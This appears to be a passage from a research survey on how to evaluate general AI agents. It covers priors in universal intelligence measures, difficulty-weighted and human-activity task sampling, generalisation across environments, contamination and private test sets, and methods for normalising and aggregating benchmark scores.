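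*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the problem to AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises universal intelligence. AIXI starts with a prior, meaning an initial probability for each environment, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable strategy, such as always pressing the left button, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives every environment some probability but makes one very likely, in which the agent gets no further reward once it departs from the strategy. AIXI then keeps pressing the left button for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and doesn't find out that the other buttons are safe because it never tries them.

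AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the test uses a different prior from its own. Any computable strategy can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test's prior is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this dependence explicit by treating the prior as part of the definition. It also equates maximal intelligence with optimal behaviour under that prior, so the top score goes to an agent whose assumptions match the test's weights.

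Weighting environments equally would not solve the problem, even in a finite collection. Hibbard considers all environments that have a given number of internal states and never return to an earlier one. If they all count equally, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for an action in some state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives 0, and the agent cannot tell from earlier events which one it is in. A useful test has to give more weight to environments where the past helps predict the future.

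In defense of the measure, Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice to simple machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution. Legg and Veness accept that bad machines exist but argue that a simple and natural one should give sensible results. Their results with BF, the first machine they tried, stayed much the same when they changed the number of possible symbols, swapped the order of reward and observation, or raised the computing limit.

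The objections rule out a mathematical guarantee that the choice does not matter, but they do not show that BF is a bad choice. Hibbard's machine is plainly rigged, and Leike and Hutter call one of their other constructions unnatural. But Legg and Veness tried only small changes to one language. A more convincing check would run the same agents on several quite different languages and see whether they rank in the same order. Until someone does that, an AIQ score supports a claim about an agent's ability to learn from short BF programs, and a more tentative claim about its ability to learn in simple computable environments in general.

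### Sampling by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to decide how much each level of difficulty should count before choosing the tasks for each level. He defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy is acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen by the designer.

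Suppose ε is 0.1, so a policy must score at least 0.9 to succeed. If the best 5-bit policy for a task scores 0.6, the best 12-bit policy 0.92 and the best 30-bit policy 0.99, and no policy shorter than 12 bits reaches 0.9, the task's difficulty is 12. Even an intricate environment has the lowest difficulty if it always gives the maximum reward, because the simplest policy succeeds. An environment that never gives any reward has infinite difficulty. Both kinds of environment are useless, and designers can exclude them by leaving out the extremes of the scale.

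The idea comes from the C-test, an earlier test in which people continue sequences of letters. For example, the next letter after a, d, g, j is m. The C-test uses the same number of sequences at each level of difficulty and adds up the success rates, optionally giving harder levels more weight. In preliminary experiments, people did worse on harder sequences, and their scores correlated with their results on IQ tests.

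Within a level, the designer can also vary the solutions. Hernández-Orallo describes a sampling method that gives every policy of the relevant length the same weight, then draws tasks that each policy can solve. This matters when one solution fits far more tasks than another. If 90 mazes at some level can be solved by following the left wall and 10 require the agent to remember a code, an agent that only follows walls scores 90% on a plain sample. If the two solutions count equally, it scores 50%. Hernández-Orallo finds it simpler to weight the tasks directly, and thinks the extra step is worthwhile only if designers are already generating tasks and policies together. The step looks more valuable than that for a claim about general ability, since it prevents one routine from determining most of a level's score.

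An agent whose program is L bits long cannot succeed at a task of difficulty greater than L, because a task's difficulty is the length of the shortest program that solves it. The agent's total score across all difficulty levels is therefore finite even if every level counts equally, so harder tasks need not count for less, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 40 scores twice as high as one that stops at 20. For a language model with billions of parameters, the limit is far too high to matter, so a practical test needs a maximum difficulty. Hernández-Orallo suggests that 200 bits would be more than enough.

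The obvious drawback is that finding the shortest solution takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness point out that establishing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that designers can do this work before the test, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are better than thousands of uninformative ones. This reply is persuasive for letter sequences and small puzzles, but much less so for a booking system, where nobody could search through all the policies. The lengths also depend on the language used to write the policies, so the choice of reference machine still matters.

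Burnell and colleagues use a less laborious substitute, rating tasks by visible features that should make them harder. They reanalysed 99 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which 68 agents had to reach rewards in a simulated arena. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern. Someone choosing between them could therefore predict Juohmaru's failures much better than Sparklemotion's. Across all the agents, however, size and distance had correlations of only −0.13 and −0.20 with success, so other factors mostly determined whether an attempt succeeded.

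When a test is organised by difficulty, evaluators can conclude that an agent copes with tasks up to about a certain level. Adding 1,000 trivial trials would not change that conclusion, because they would all fall into one level. However, evaluators cannot infer from the conclusion alone how often the agent will succeed in actual use, because that depends on how common tasks at each level are there.

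### Sampling from what people do

Legg and Veness observed that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and that ideally each challenge would come up about as often as it does in reality. Such a machine would be very hard to build. Drawing tasks from records of what people do is an easier way to get closer to reality.

Ying and colleagues took this approach to approximate their proposed distribution of human games. Nobody has a list of all the games people might invent, so they started with 7,500 from the Apple App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then scored the remaining games on four requirements. Each game had to be playable within a few minutes, simple enough to rewrite for a web browser, and possible to score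 with a number, and it could not require extensive knowledge specific to that game, as poker does. The 100 games that remained became the first collection on their platform, AI GameStore.

Each filter moved the sample away from the intended distribution. The time limit excludes games that take many hours, where long-term planning may matter most. The rating threshold favours games that please the people who choose to review them. Ying and colleagues also weight all 100 games equally in their overall score, regardless of how many people play each one. Since the collection is limited to casual digital games, a high score would be good evidence that an agent can learn popular games of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can learn human games in general.

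Paid work is another source, and is more directly connected to economic usefulness. The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of freelance projects that clients paid for. Even with a perfect record of such projects, designers have to decide whether to weight them equally or by price. In a market with 90 logo designs at $50 each and 10 animated films at $2,000 each, an agent that can make every logo and no film would complete 90% of the projects but only 18% of the work by value. The share of projects is more relevant to estimating how many clients the agent could serve, and the share of value to estimating its effect on freelancers' income.

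If the weights are stated, a sample of this kind can be used to estimate roughly what share of a particular market's projects, or of its spending, the agent could handle, which neither of the mathematical approaches allows. The estimate applies only to the market and period the sample came from. Freelance platforms leave out most salaried work and all unpaid work. If agents take over the easy projects, the projects people still pay humans to do will be harder than those in the original sample. Popular games and common jobs are also the ones an agent is most likely to have seen in training, so a high score may reflect familiarity more than an ability to adapt.

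Designers can combine the two approaches by drawing tasks from human activity and rating each one for difficulty. A company could then predict an agent's performance on its own work by weighting the agent's success rate at each difficulty level by the share of its work at that level. The prediction would be reliable only if the company's tasks resembled the benchmark's tasks at the same level. An agent that can handle a legal contract may still fail at an equally hard spreadsheet.

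## How much diversity is needed before a score predicts performance in new environments?

A benchmark of 1,000 tasks can cover 1,000 different situations, or one situation 1,000 times. How far its score carries depends on what changes from one task to the next. For the railway agent described earlier, the next task could be any of these:

- a new instance of a known task, such as another cancelled train on another route
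- a new task in a known environment, such as a group booking
- a new environment of a known kind, such as another railway's system
- an environment with new rules or a new interface, such as a hospital's appointment desk, or a booking site that accepts only mouse clicks

The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, cited earlier for distinguishing new tasks from new environments, adds two more levels: new wording for the same request, and new subject areas, such as travel instead of shopping. But subject and rules can change separately. A hotel site may work almost exactly like an online shop, and a redesign can replace a shop's whole interface without changing what it sells.

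*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong et al., 2026) defines a new environment as one that changes the possible actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes or what feedback it gets. A new task changes none of these rules. By this definition, 10,000 shopping tasks on one site all belong to the same environment.

### New levels of a familiar game

The clearest measurements for new instances date from 2018 and 2019, when agents learned games from the pixels on the screen with no prior knowledge. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. They trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000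 levels, plus one agent that got a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives success rates on training levels and on new ones, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Simple network: training / new | Deeper network: training / new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% / 67% | 99% / 67% |
| 500 | 98% / 71% | 99% / 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% / 78% | 98% / 96% |
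| 16,000 | 89% / 88% | 98% / 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% / 90% | 98% / 98% |

With 100 training levels, both agents scored almost perfectly in training but failed a third of the new levels. The simple network's training score was misleading because it fell by 10 points while performance on new levels rose by 21.

The table also shows why no standard number of levels is enough. At 4,000 levels, the deeper network had nearly closed the gap, while the simple one was still 12 points short. The number needed also depends on the game. On randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 87% of new ones, and the gap shrank to about a point only at 64,000 levels.

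*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen and found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In another test, agents always met the levels in the same order, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. They seemed to make progress, becoming competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

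A small gap can also mislead, because an agent that plays badly everywhere has no gap. Cobbe and colleagues noticed this in some of their games, and Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, later measured it by running a random player on the same levels. In the game Heist, trained agents scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference well within chance. Longer training raised the agents' score on practised levels to 6.94, about twice what random play scored there, but did not improve their score on new levels.

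The comparison also depends on how the agent picks its moves. In the game Miner, agents that sampled moves according to their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, five times the random score. The same agents scored 0.60, half the random score, when they always took the most probable move. Keshari trained agents for far fewer steps than the original experiments did, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Procgen agents can perform. But they are a good reason to report the random score next to every result on new levels.

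All of these tests used new levels of a game that the agent had practised. Solving 98% of new CoinRun levels is no evidence that an agent can play any other game. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers created four additional games for evaluating the entries.

### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

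Agents built on language models start with a great deal of knowledge, so they might transfer better. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* with two small models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments and tested it in all five: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world (BabyAI).

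Training carried over well within an environment but very little between environments. After the larger model practised only easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17 to 78. Averaged over both models and all five choices of training environment, scores rose by 46 points where the model had trained and by 3 points elsewhere.

Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. Training in the grid world raised the larger model's score there from 67 to 89 but cut its WebShop score from 29 to 10. The same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15 to 28. So how one model transfers between two environments may not predict how another will.

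Similarity is also hard to judge by eye. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than a model trained on household chores did, even though the chores look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues found that transfer was better from environments that show the agent a lot of information at each step and require longer plans. They had only four environments, so many other properties could fit the same pattern. Their follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence, because they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw in training without changing the tasks, and transfer consistently improved.

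A list of subjects (shopping, household, science) is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is diverse, since two environments may demand the same skills even if they look unrelated, or different skills even if they look alike.

These studies used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained each one intensively in a single environment. Leading developers train much larger models in many environments at once, and Xi and colleagues got more balanced results from training on a mixture of environments. The drop is probably smaller for a frontier model, but neither study measured it.

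### How many environments are enough?

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, and its success rate varies between environments with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A benchmark draws m environments at random and runs n tasks in each. The standard error of its average score is

SE = √(σ²/m + τ²/(mn))

where σ is the spread between environments (20 points) and τ is the spread of individual passes and failures within an environment (about 46 points in this case). With 10 environments and 100 tasks in each, the standard error is 6.5 points. With 100 environments and 10 tasks in each, it is 2.5 points, for the same 1,000 tasks.

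The value of σ depends on the claim. An agent's success rate may vary by 5 percentage points between railways and by 30 between kinds of software. The sample must therefore include many examples of whatever the claim covers, such as many kinds of software for a claim about unfamiliar software. The formula also assumes random sampling, but most benchmark makers use the environments they were able to build.

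Even a perfectly known average is a poor forecast for any single environment. In the example, a company with one unfamiliar system should expect a success rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%. It would want to know σ as much as the average, but most benchmarks don't report σ. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* describes a web agent that scored 43.1% overall but succeeded at 61.3% of forum tasks and 14.6% of content management tasks. The survey proposes publishing the standard deviation across categories next to the overall score. Both are necessary because an agent that fails in every category also has a low standard deviation.

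When each environment has few tasks, evaluators using this proposal should subtract the part of the measured spread that they would expect from chance. With 10 tasks per environment, for example, chance would make a true spread of 20 points look like about 25.

### Measuring the difference between environments

Counting environments only makes sense if they differ. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the behavioural distance between two environments. They define it as the largest difference, across a chosen group of agents, between the probabilities of everything the same agent could observe, do and receive as feedback in each environment over a fixed number of steps. If the distance is zero, those agents cannot tell the two environments apart, however different the environments' code is.

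That makes the measure useful for finding disguised duplicates, but much less useful for deciding whether two environments are different enough. If a designer renames every station on the railway, the agent sees different text and the distance becomes large, although the old routine still works. Testing an agent tuned for one environment in the other, as Xi and colleagues did, checks more directly whether the agent has to do something different, but it requires a training run for each environment.

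Zhang and colleagues also list what the makers of a large suite should report. In plain terms:

- Executability: how many environments run without crashing, and do they replay identically from the same settings?
- Signals: how many have a checkable right answer, and does the reward stay the same when the same thing happens again?
- Coverage: which parts of the rules vary, and can a tester change one and hold the others fixed?
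- Complexity: how many steps does the shortest solution take, how many actions are available, and how late does feedback come?
- Efficiency: what does each working environment cost to produce and run?

The questions about crashes and rewards matter because automatic generation makes it easy to produce environments that look varied but don't work. If 200 of a suite's 1,000 environments have unreliable rewards, the noise will look like variation between environments and inflate σ. The examples tabulated by Zhang and colleagues show how limited reporting still is, since the table has no column for behavioural distance. It does list actions and lines of code per environment, which average 18.6 and 863 for EnvScaler, a suite of generated tool environments, and 6.1 and 973 for AutoEnv, which generates environments with different rules. Zhang and colleagues rightly call line counts a coarse measure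 of engineering effort, since a long program can have an easy solution.

Larger suites also bring diminishing returns, at least for training, according to *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues concede that when an agent will always work in one stable system, adding tasks in that system may be more useful than adding environments.

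### Benchmarks that rise and fall together

Another way to judge diversity is to compare models' results across benchmarks. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on all the others, each additional benchmark adds little information about which model is better.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard. All had scores on the same 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate professional work or test tool use over many steps. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

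It is possible to work out roughly what that implies. If every pair had a correlation of exactly r, the average of n benchmarks would predict this share of the variance between models on another benchmark:

n·r² / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With a correlation of r = 0.79 between benchmarks, one benchmark would predict 62% of the variance in scores on a new one, and the average of eleven would predict 77%. This estimate fits the data well, since Zhu found that the average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance on the four work-related ones. A hundred more benchmarks of the same sort would add less than 2 points, because the share can never exceed r, or 79%. Only benchmarks of a different sort could predict most of the remaining variance.

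Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many underlying dimensions, or factors, explain a set of scores. A common rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than it would in random data of the same size. By that rule, Zhu kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also kept one, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five for 19 groups of reasoning problems, although the largest accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three and eight factors, using different tasks and, in one case, a looser rule.

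The smaller dimensions can still be useful. Zhu predicted 81% of the variance on the work-related benchmarks using three factors, compared with 77% using a plain average. The three factors did better with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related analysis in which the second dimension was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. That dimension would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model to read diagrams, even if it explains little of the variance.

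A shared factor need not be a general ability. Kearns argues that it largely reflects model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the groups of problems from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns used a statistical model that accounts for size, the dominant factor split into two of similar weight (41% and 36%). Size may not have caused this split, because the scores had also been mathematically transformed, and a version with the transformation but without size split in almost the same way (41% and 37%). The fall in correlation is better evidence, and it suggests that size explains some of the overlap but leaves much of it unexplained.

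Most developers of leading models no longer publish their models' sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the main factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the date's effect cut the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for that drop runs from below zero to 33 percentage points.

Training data could produce the same pattern. If each new generation of models is trained on more coding, searching and office work, scores on all three will rise together, even if the skills are unrelated. But scores can also move in opposite directions, as in the grid-world experiment, where one model gained 22 points in one environment and lost 18 in another. High correlations are therefore partly a result of how developers currently build models. A designer who drops a benchmark because it seems redundant may lose the only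 test that would detect an agent that is strong in some skills and weak in others.

### What counts as unseen?

Researchers use "unseen" in at least two senses. Xi and colleagues call an environment unseen if they did not train the model in it. But BabyAI has been public since 2018 and WebShop since 2022, so the underlying models may well have read about both. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) uses the word for games such as Sokoban and Sudoku whose states don't match what the model already knows, even though the agents then train on them. Training on those games barely improved success on a single attempt, and the share of puzzles that agents solved at least once in several attempts fell.

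It is nearly impossible to establish that an environment is new in the strictest sense to a model trained on much of the web. The model may have read a description of the environment or, worse, the test tasks or their solutions may have been in its training data (contamination). AI companies also buy practice environments, including imitations of widely used software, and seldom publish a list. If an agent has practiced for weeks in a copy of a booking system, testing it on that system measures how well it handles new tasks in a familiar environment. Its score will overstate how well it would do in unfamiliar software.

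Prior exposure can also make an agent look more robust than it is. Liu and colleagues gave a model demonstrations from several environments before reinforcement learning. Its performance in those environments held up while it trained elsewhere, but dropped sharply in environments the demonstrations had left out. A benchmark that overlaps with the demonstrations would miss that drop.

Private test sets partly solve this problem, because developers can't train on tasks that only the evaluation team has, or write the solutions into a harness. But what a private set tests still depends on how it differs from the public material. Private CoinRun levels from the public generator would test only new levels of the same game. Private games with different rules, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses for ARC-AGI-3, support a broader claim about performance in new environments.

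Keeping tasks private also becomes less effective as they are reused. Many models run only on their developers' servers, so evaluators have to send the private tasks there and rely on the developers' promise not to keep them. Repeated testing leaks information even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an agent to a private test of 100 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% by luck. Limiting submissions helps, as does a final test on tasks that weren't used to choose the version.

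The main drawback of a private set is that outsiders can't check it. Buchanan and colleagues could find the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 because they had access to them. Evaluators could publish each private set when they retire it so that others could correct the old scores, but the evaluators would then have to keep building new environments.

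## How should rewards be put on a common scale?

Average human play scores about 2 points more than random play in the Atari game Double Dunk, and about 16,000 points more in Atlantis. If an evaluator added the two scores, Double Dunk would have almost no effect on the total. *Atari-5* (2022) lists these reference scores for the 57 games commonly used as a benchmark.

Games also differ in how well random play scores relative to a human. Random play scores 12,850 points in Atlantis, where a human scores 29,028, but only 1.72 in Breakout, where a human scores 30.5. An agent with half the human score has therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between random and human play in Atlantis, but nearly half of it in Breakout.

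Scores also depend on how long an episode is allowed to last. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that a good agent never dies in easy games such as Atlantis, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Some researchers stopped episodes after 5 minutes and others after 30, so the same agent could score about six times higher under the longer limit.

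### A shared zero

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object to Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on total reward, because capped environments typically give most of their reward early. In one example, a robot sees a ball in one of three cells and has three buttons. Pressing the matching button gives a reward of 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. A robot that needs ten presses to work out the rule has less than 0.1% of the reward left, so its score depends almost entirely on early luck.

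Dividing the total reward by the number of steps doesn't help, because when the total is capped, the average approaches zero for every agent as the steps increase. Removing the cap but keeping all rewards positive causes a different problem, because even a random agent then collects more reward the longer it plays.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let each reward range from −1 to 1 and score agents by their average reward per step. They also require environments to be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random expects a total of 0 in the long run. In their worked example, a white ball and a black ball sit in two of the three cells. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, pressing the black ball's button earns −1, and pressing the empty cell's button earns 0. Four arrangements are equally likely:

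| Cells 1, 2, 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, and one that always presses button 2 averages −1/4, as does one that always presses button 3. A random robot averages 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that looks for the white ball gets 1 every time. These expected scores are the same for 100 presses as for 10,000.

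Balance gives environments the same zero but not the same unit. If the designer halved every reward in this example, the environment would still be balanced, but a perfect robot would score 1/2. An average over balanced environments therefore gives more weight to those where agents can earn larger rewards.

Rewards are also hard to balance in existing environments. Legg and Veness could reverse the rewards of their random programs, but reversing the rewards in a railway environment would reward the agent for leaving passengers stranded. Researchers usually rescale the scores from existing environments afterwards instead.

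### From random play to human play

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari platform, describes several early attempts to normalise scores. One was to divide each score by the size of the random agent's score. In Freeway, random play scores close to 0, so learning agents that earned 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got above 1.

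Another method gave the worst of the compared agents a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. That keeps every game within the same range but doesn't show how good the best agent is. In Venture, the top agent got a 1 although no agent came close to human performance. The paper also considered human reference scores, but warned that people often play without trying to maximise their score and have knowledge an agent lacks.

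DeepMind adopted human scores anyway for DQN, the agent that made Atari a standard test. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula, which became known as the human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Human-normalized scoring sets random play at 0 and a professional human games tester at 1, or 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.72 points and the human scores 30.5, so an agent with 16 points gets (16 − 1.72) / (30.5 − 1.72), or about 0.5. DQN scored above 75% on this scale in more than half of 49 Atari games.

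Subtracting the random score is essential in games where random play scores well. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents learn unfamiliar games, divides each score by a human reference score and multiplies by 100, without subtracting the random score. This makes little difference in games where random play scores almost nothing, but in Atlantis random play would get 44, compared with 100 for the human reference.

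A more common criticism is about the choice of human. Toromanoff and colleagues described DeepMind's tester as a beginner, and found that world records on 58 games had a median of about 4,400% on the usual scale. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200%. With world records as the 100% mark, its median was 4.2%. Playing time explains little of this gap, although record holders often played for hours and Rainbow had 30 minutes. When they retested Rainbow under stricter conditions, removing the time limit raised its median only from 2.61% to 2.83%.

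*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for using world records on all 57 games. The comparison is demanding because a record is the best game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is usually an average over many episodes. But it shows that "superhuman" meant scoring higher than one particular tester.

The human baseline also affects comparisons between agents, because it determines how much each game counts in the average. The gap between random and human play in Double Dunk is only 2.15 points, so an agent that draws, scoring 0, gets 863%. If the human had scored 2.15 points higher, the agent would have got half that. Many baselines come from very few people. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, took its baseline from one casual PC user, who worked for about an hour and a half in total.

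Some researchers avoid human baselines. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) sets the top of each task's scale at the score of the best mixture of agents trained so far, so the scale shifts when someone trains a better agent. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a data-analysis benchmark, measures how much of the gap between a baseline result and the theoretical limit an agent closes. If the baseline has an error of 0.2 and the agent an error of 0.1, the agent has closed half the gap to zero and scores 0.5. That scale doesn't shift, but noise in the data may make the limit impossible to reach, and some tasks are noisier than others.

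### When a few games decide the average

Even with a reasonable baseline, the method of averaging can determine which agent wins. Here are the normalised scores of three imaginary agents on three games. The capped mean counts any score above 1 as 1.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
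| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.67 |

The mean ranks A far ahead because of one game. The median and the capped mean both rank B above A, but the median ranks C first even though C learned nothing in game 3. The capped mean ranks B first, and B is the only agent that matches human play in every game. But the capped mean ignores all progress beyond the human level, so an agent that scored 10 on every game would only tie with B.

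Atari research had agents much like A. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) notes that two leading agents, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human benchmark on 51 and 52 of the 57 games. They scored more than ten times the human level on some games, but often failed to learn at all on the games where they fell short. For a claim about general ability, those failures matter more than another tenfold win at an easy game. Badia and colleagues built Agent57 to beat the benchmark on every game, and used capped scores to track its progress on the last six.

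Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for summaries that depend less on luck. They trained five agents 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that medians from the usual handful of runs were too variable to rank the agents reliably. Even with 100 runs each, two medians for the same agent could differ by 20%. They recommended several measures to replace or supplement the mean and median:

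- The interquartile mean pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 40, it is 0.65, while the plain mean is about 5.5.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, usually 1. In the table above, it is 0.33 for A and 0 for B.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen game. For A against B it is one in three. It ignores the size of each win.
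- A performance profile is a curve that shows the share of runs above each possible score. If one agent's curve is above another's throughout, the first is better by any reasonable measure. In practice the curves often cross.

They also asked researchers to publish an uncertainty range with every summary. To calculate it, a program repeatedly draws a new set from each game's existing runs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the summary each time.

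Atari researchers have followed much of this advice. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the interquartile mean, a capped score and the probability of improvement. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the interquartile mean with a 95% interval as best practice. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because agents' very high scores on Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate a plain mean.

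The interquartile mean works well for comparing training methods on a few runs, but poorly for judging whether an agent is general. MuZero fell short of the human benchmark on 6 of 57 games, about 11%, and all six scores would be in the bottom quarter, which the calculation discards. Raising them all from zero to just below the human level would leave MuZero's interquartile mean unchanged. A report on a general agent should therefore include the optimality gap, or at least the scores on the worst games.

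*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* sorts each agent's scores and compares them from the worst to the median. One agent counts as better only if it scores at least as high at every point in that range and strictly higher at one or more. By this rule, B beats A in the table, but B and C can't be ranked because C has the higher median and the lower worst score. The rule always keeps failures visible, but it often leaves agents unranked.

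### Ranking without a common scale

Another option is to compare agents only within each task. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats every task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. Tasks scored in seconds, points or error rates can then contribute to one result without rescaling.

The choice of voting rule still matters. In the table, B beats A on two games out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, which is an agent that wins more tasks than it loses against each other agent. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the winner at random. It sets each agent's probability so that the agent picked would, on average, win at least as many tasks as it loses against any other agent. A Condorcet winner would get a probability of 1, but here each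 agent gets one third.

By using probabilities, maximal lotteries can also guarantee two reasonable properties that no rule can guarantee together without them: a Condorcet winner always comes first, and an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set.

Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to published results for eight agents on 54 Atari games. All nine ranked Rainbow first, and only A3C changed position relative to the others. It ranged from second to fifth, partly because it came first on many games and some rules give first places extra weight. On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every rule.

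Voting ignores the size of each win. If one agent succeeds at 51% of attempts on three tasks and 10% on two others, and its rival succeeds at 50% on the first three and 90% on the last two, the first agent wins by three votes to two, although most companies would rather have the second. A vote also does not show how often the winner succeeds, so it cannot support a claim about performance in new environments unless the scores are reported with it.

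### Copies of the same task

Voting still gives extra weight to duplicated tasks, because each copy adds a vote. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) argue that redundant copies of a task or an agent should not change the result. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) raises the same concern about benchmarks with many slight variants of one environment.

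Suppose agent X succeeds in 90% of attempts on an arcade task and 20% on a language task. Agent Y succeeds in 50% and 60% respectively, and agent Z in 60% and 30%. X and Y both average 55%, and Z averages 45%. If the designers add three copies of the arcade task, the averages become 76% for X, 52% for Y and 54% for Z, so Z overtakes Y.

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution, Nash averaging, sets the weights through a game. One player picks agents to get a high score, while an opponent picks task weights to keep that score low. The first player can get more than 55% by picking X if the arcade task has more than half the weight, or Y if it has less. The opponent therefore does best by giving each task half the weight. With four copies of the arcade task, the copies share that half, and the scores remain 55%, 55% and 45%.

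Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 entries on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied with the best agents. They concluded that agents had seemed better than humans because the collection has too many games that suit agents. This is plausible, but the method also favours that conclusion, because the opponent is designed to give weight to games where the strongest agents do badly.

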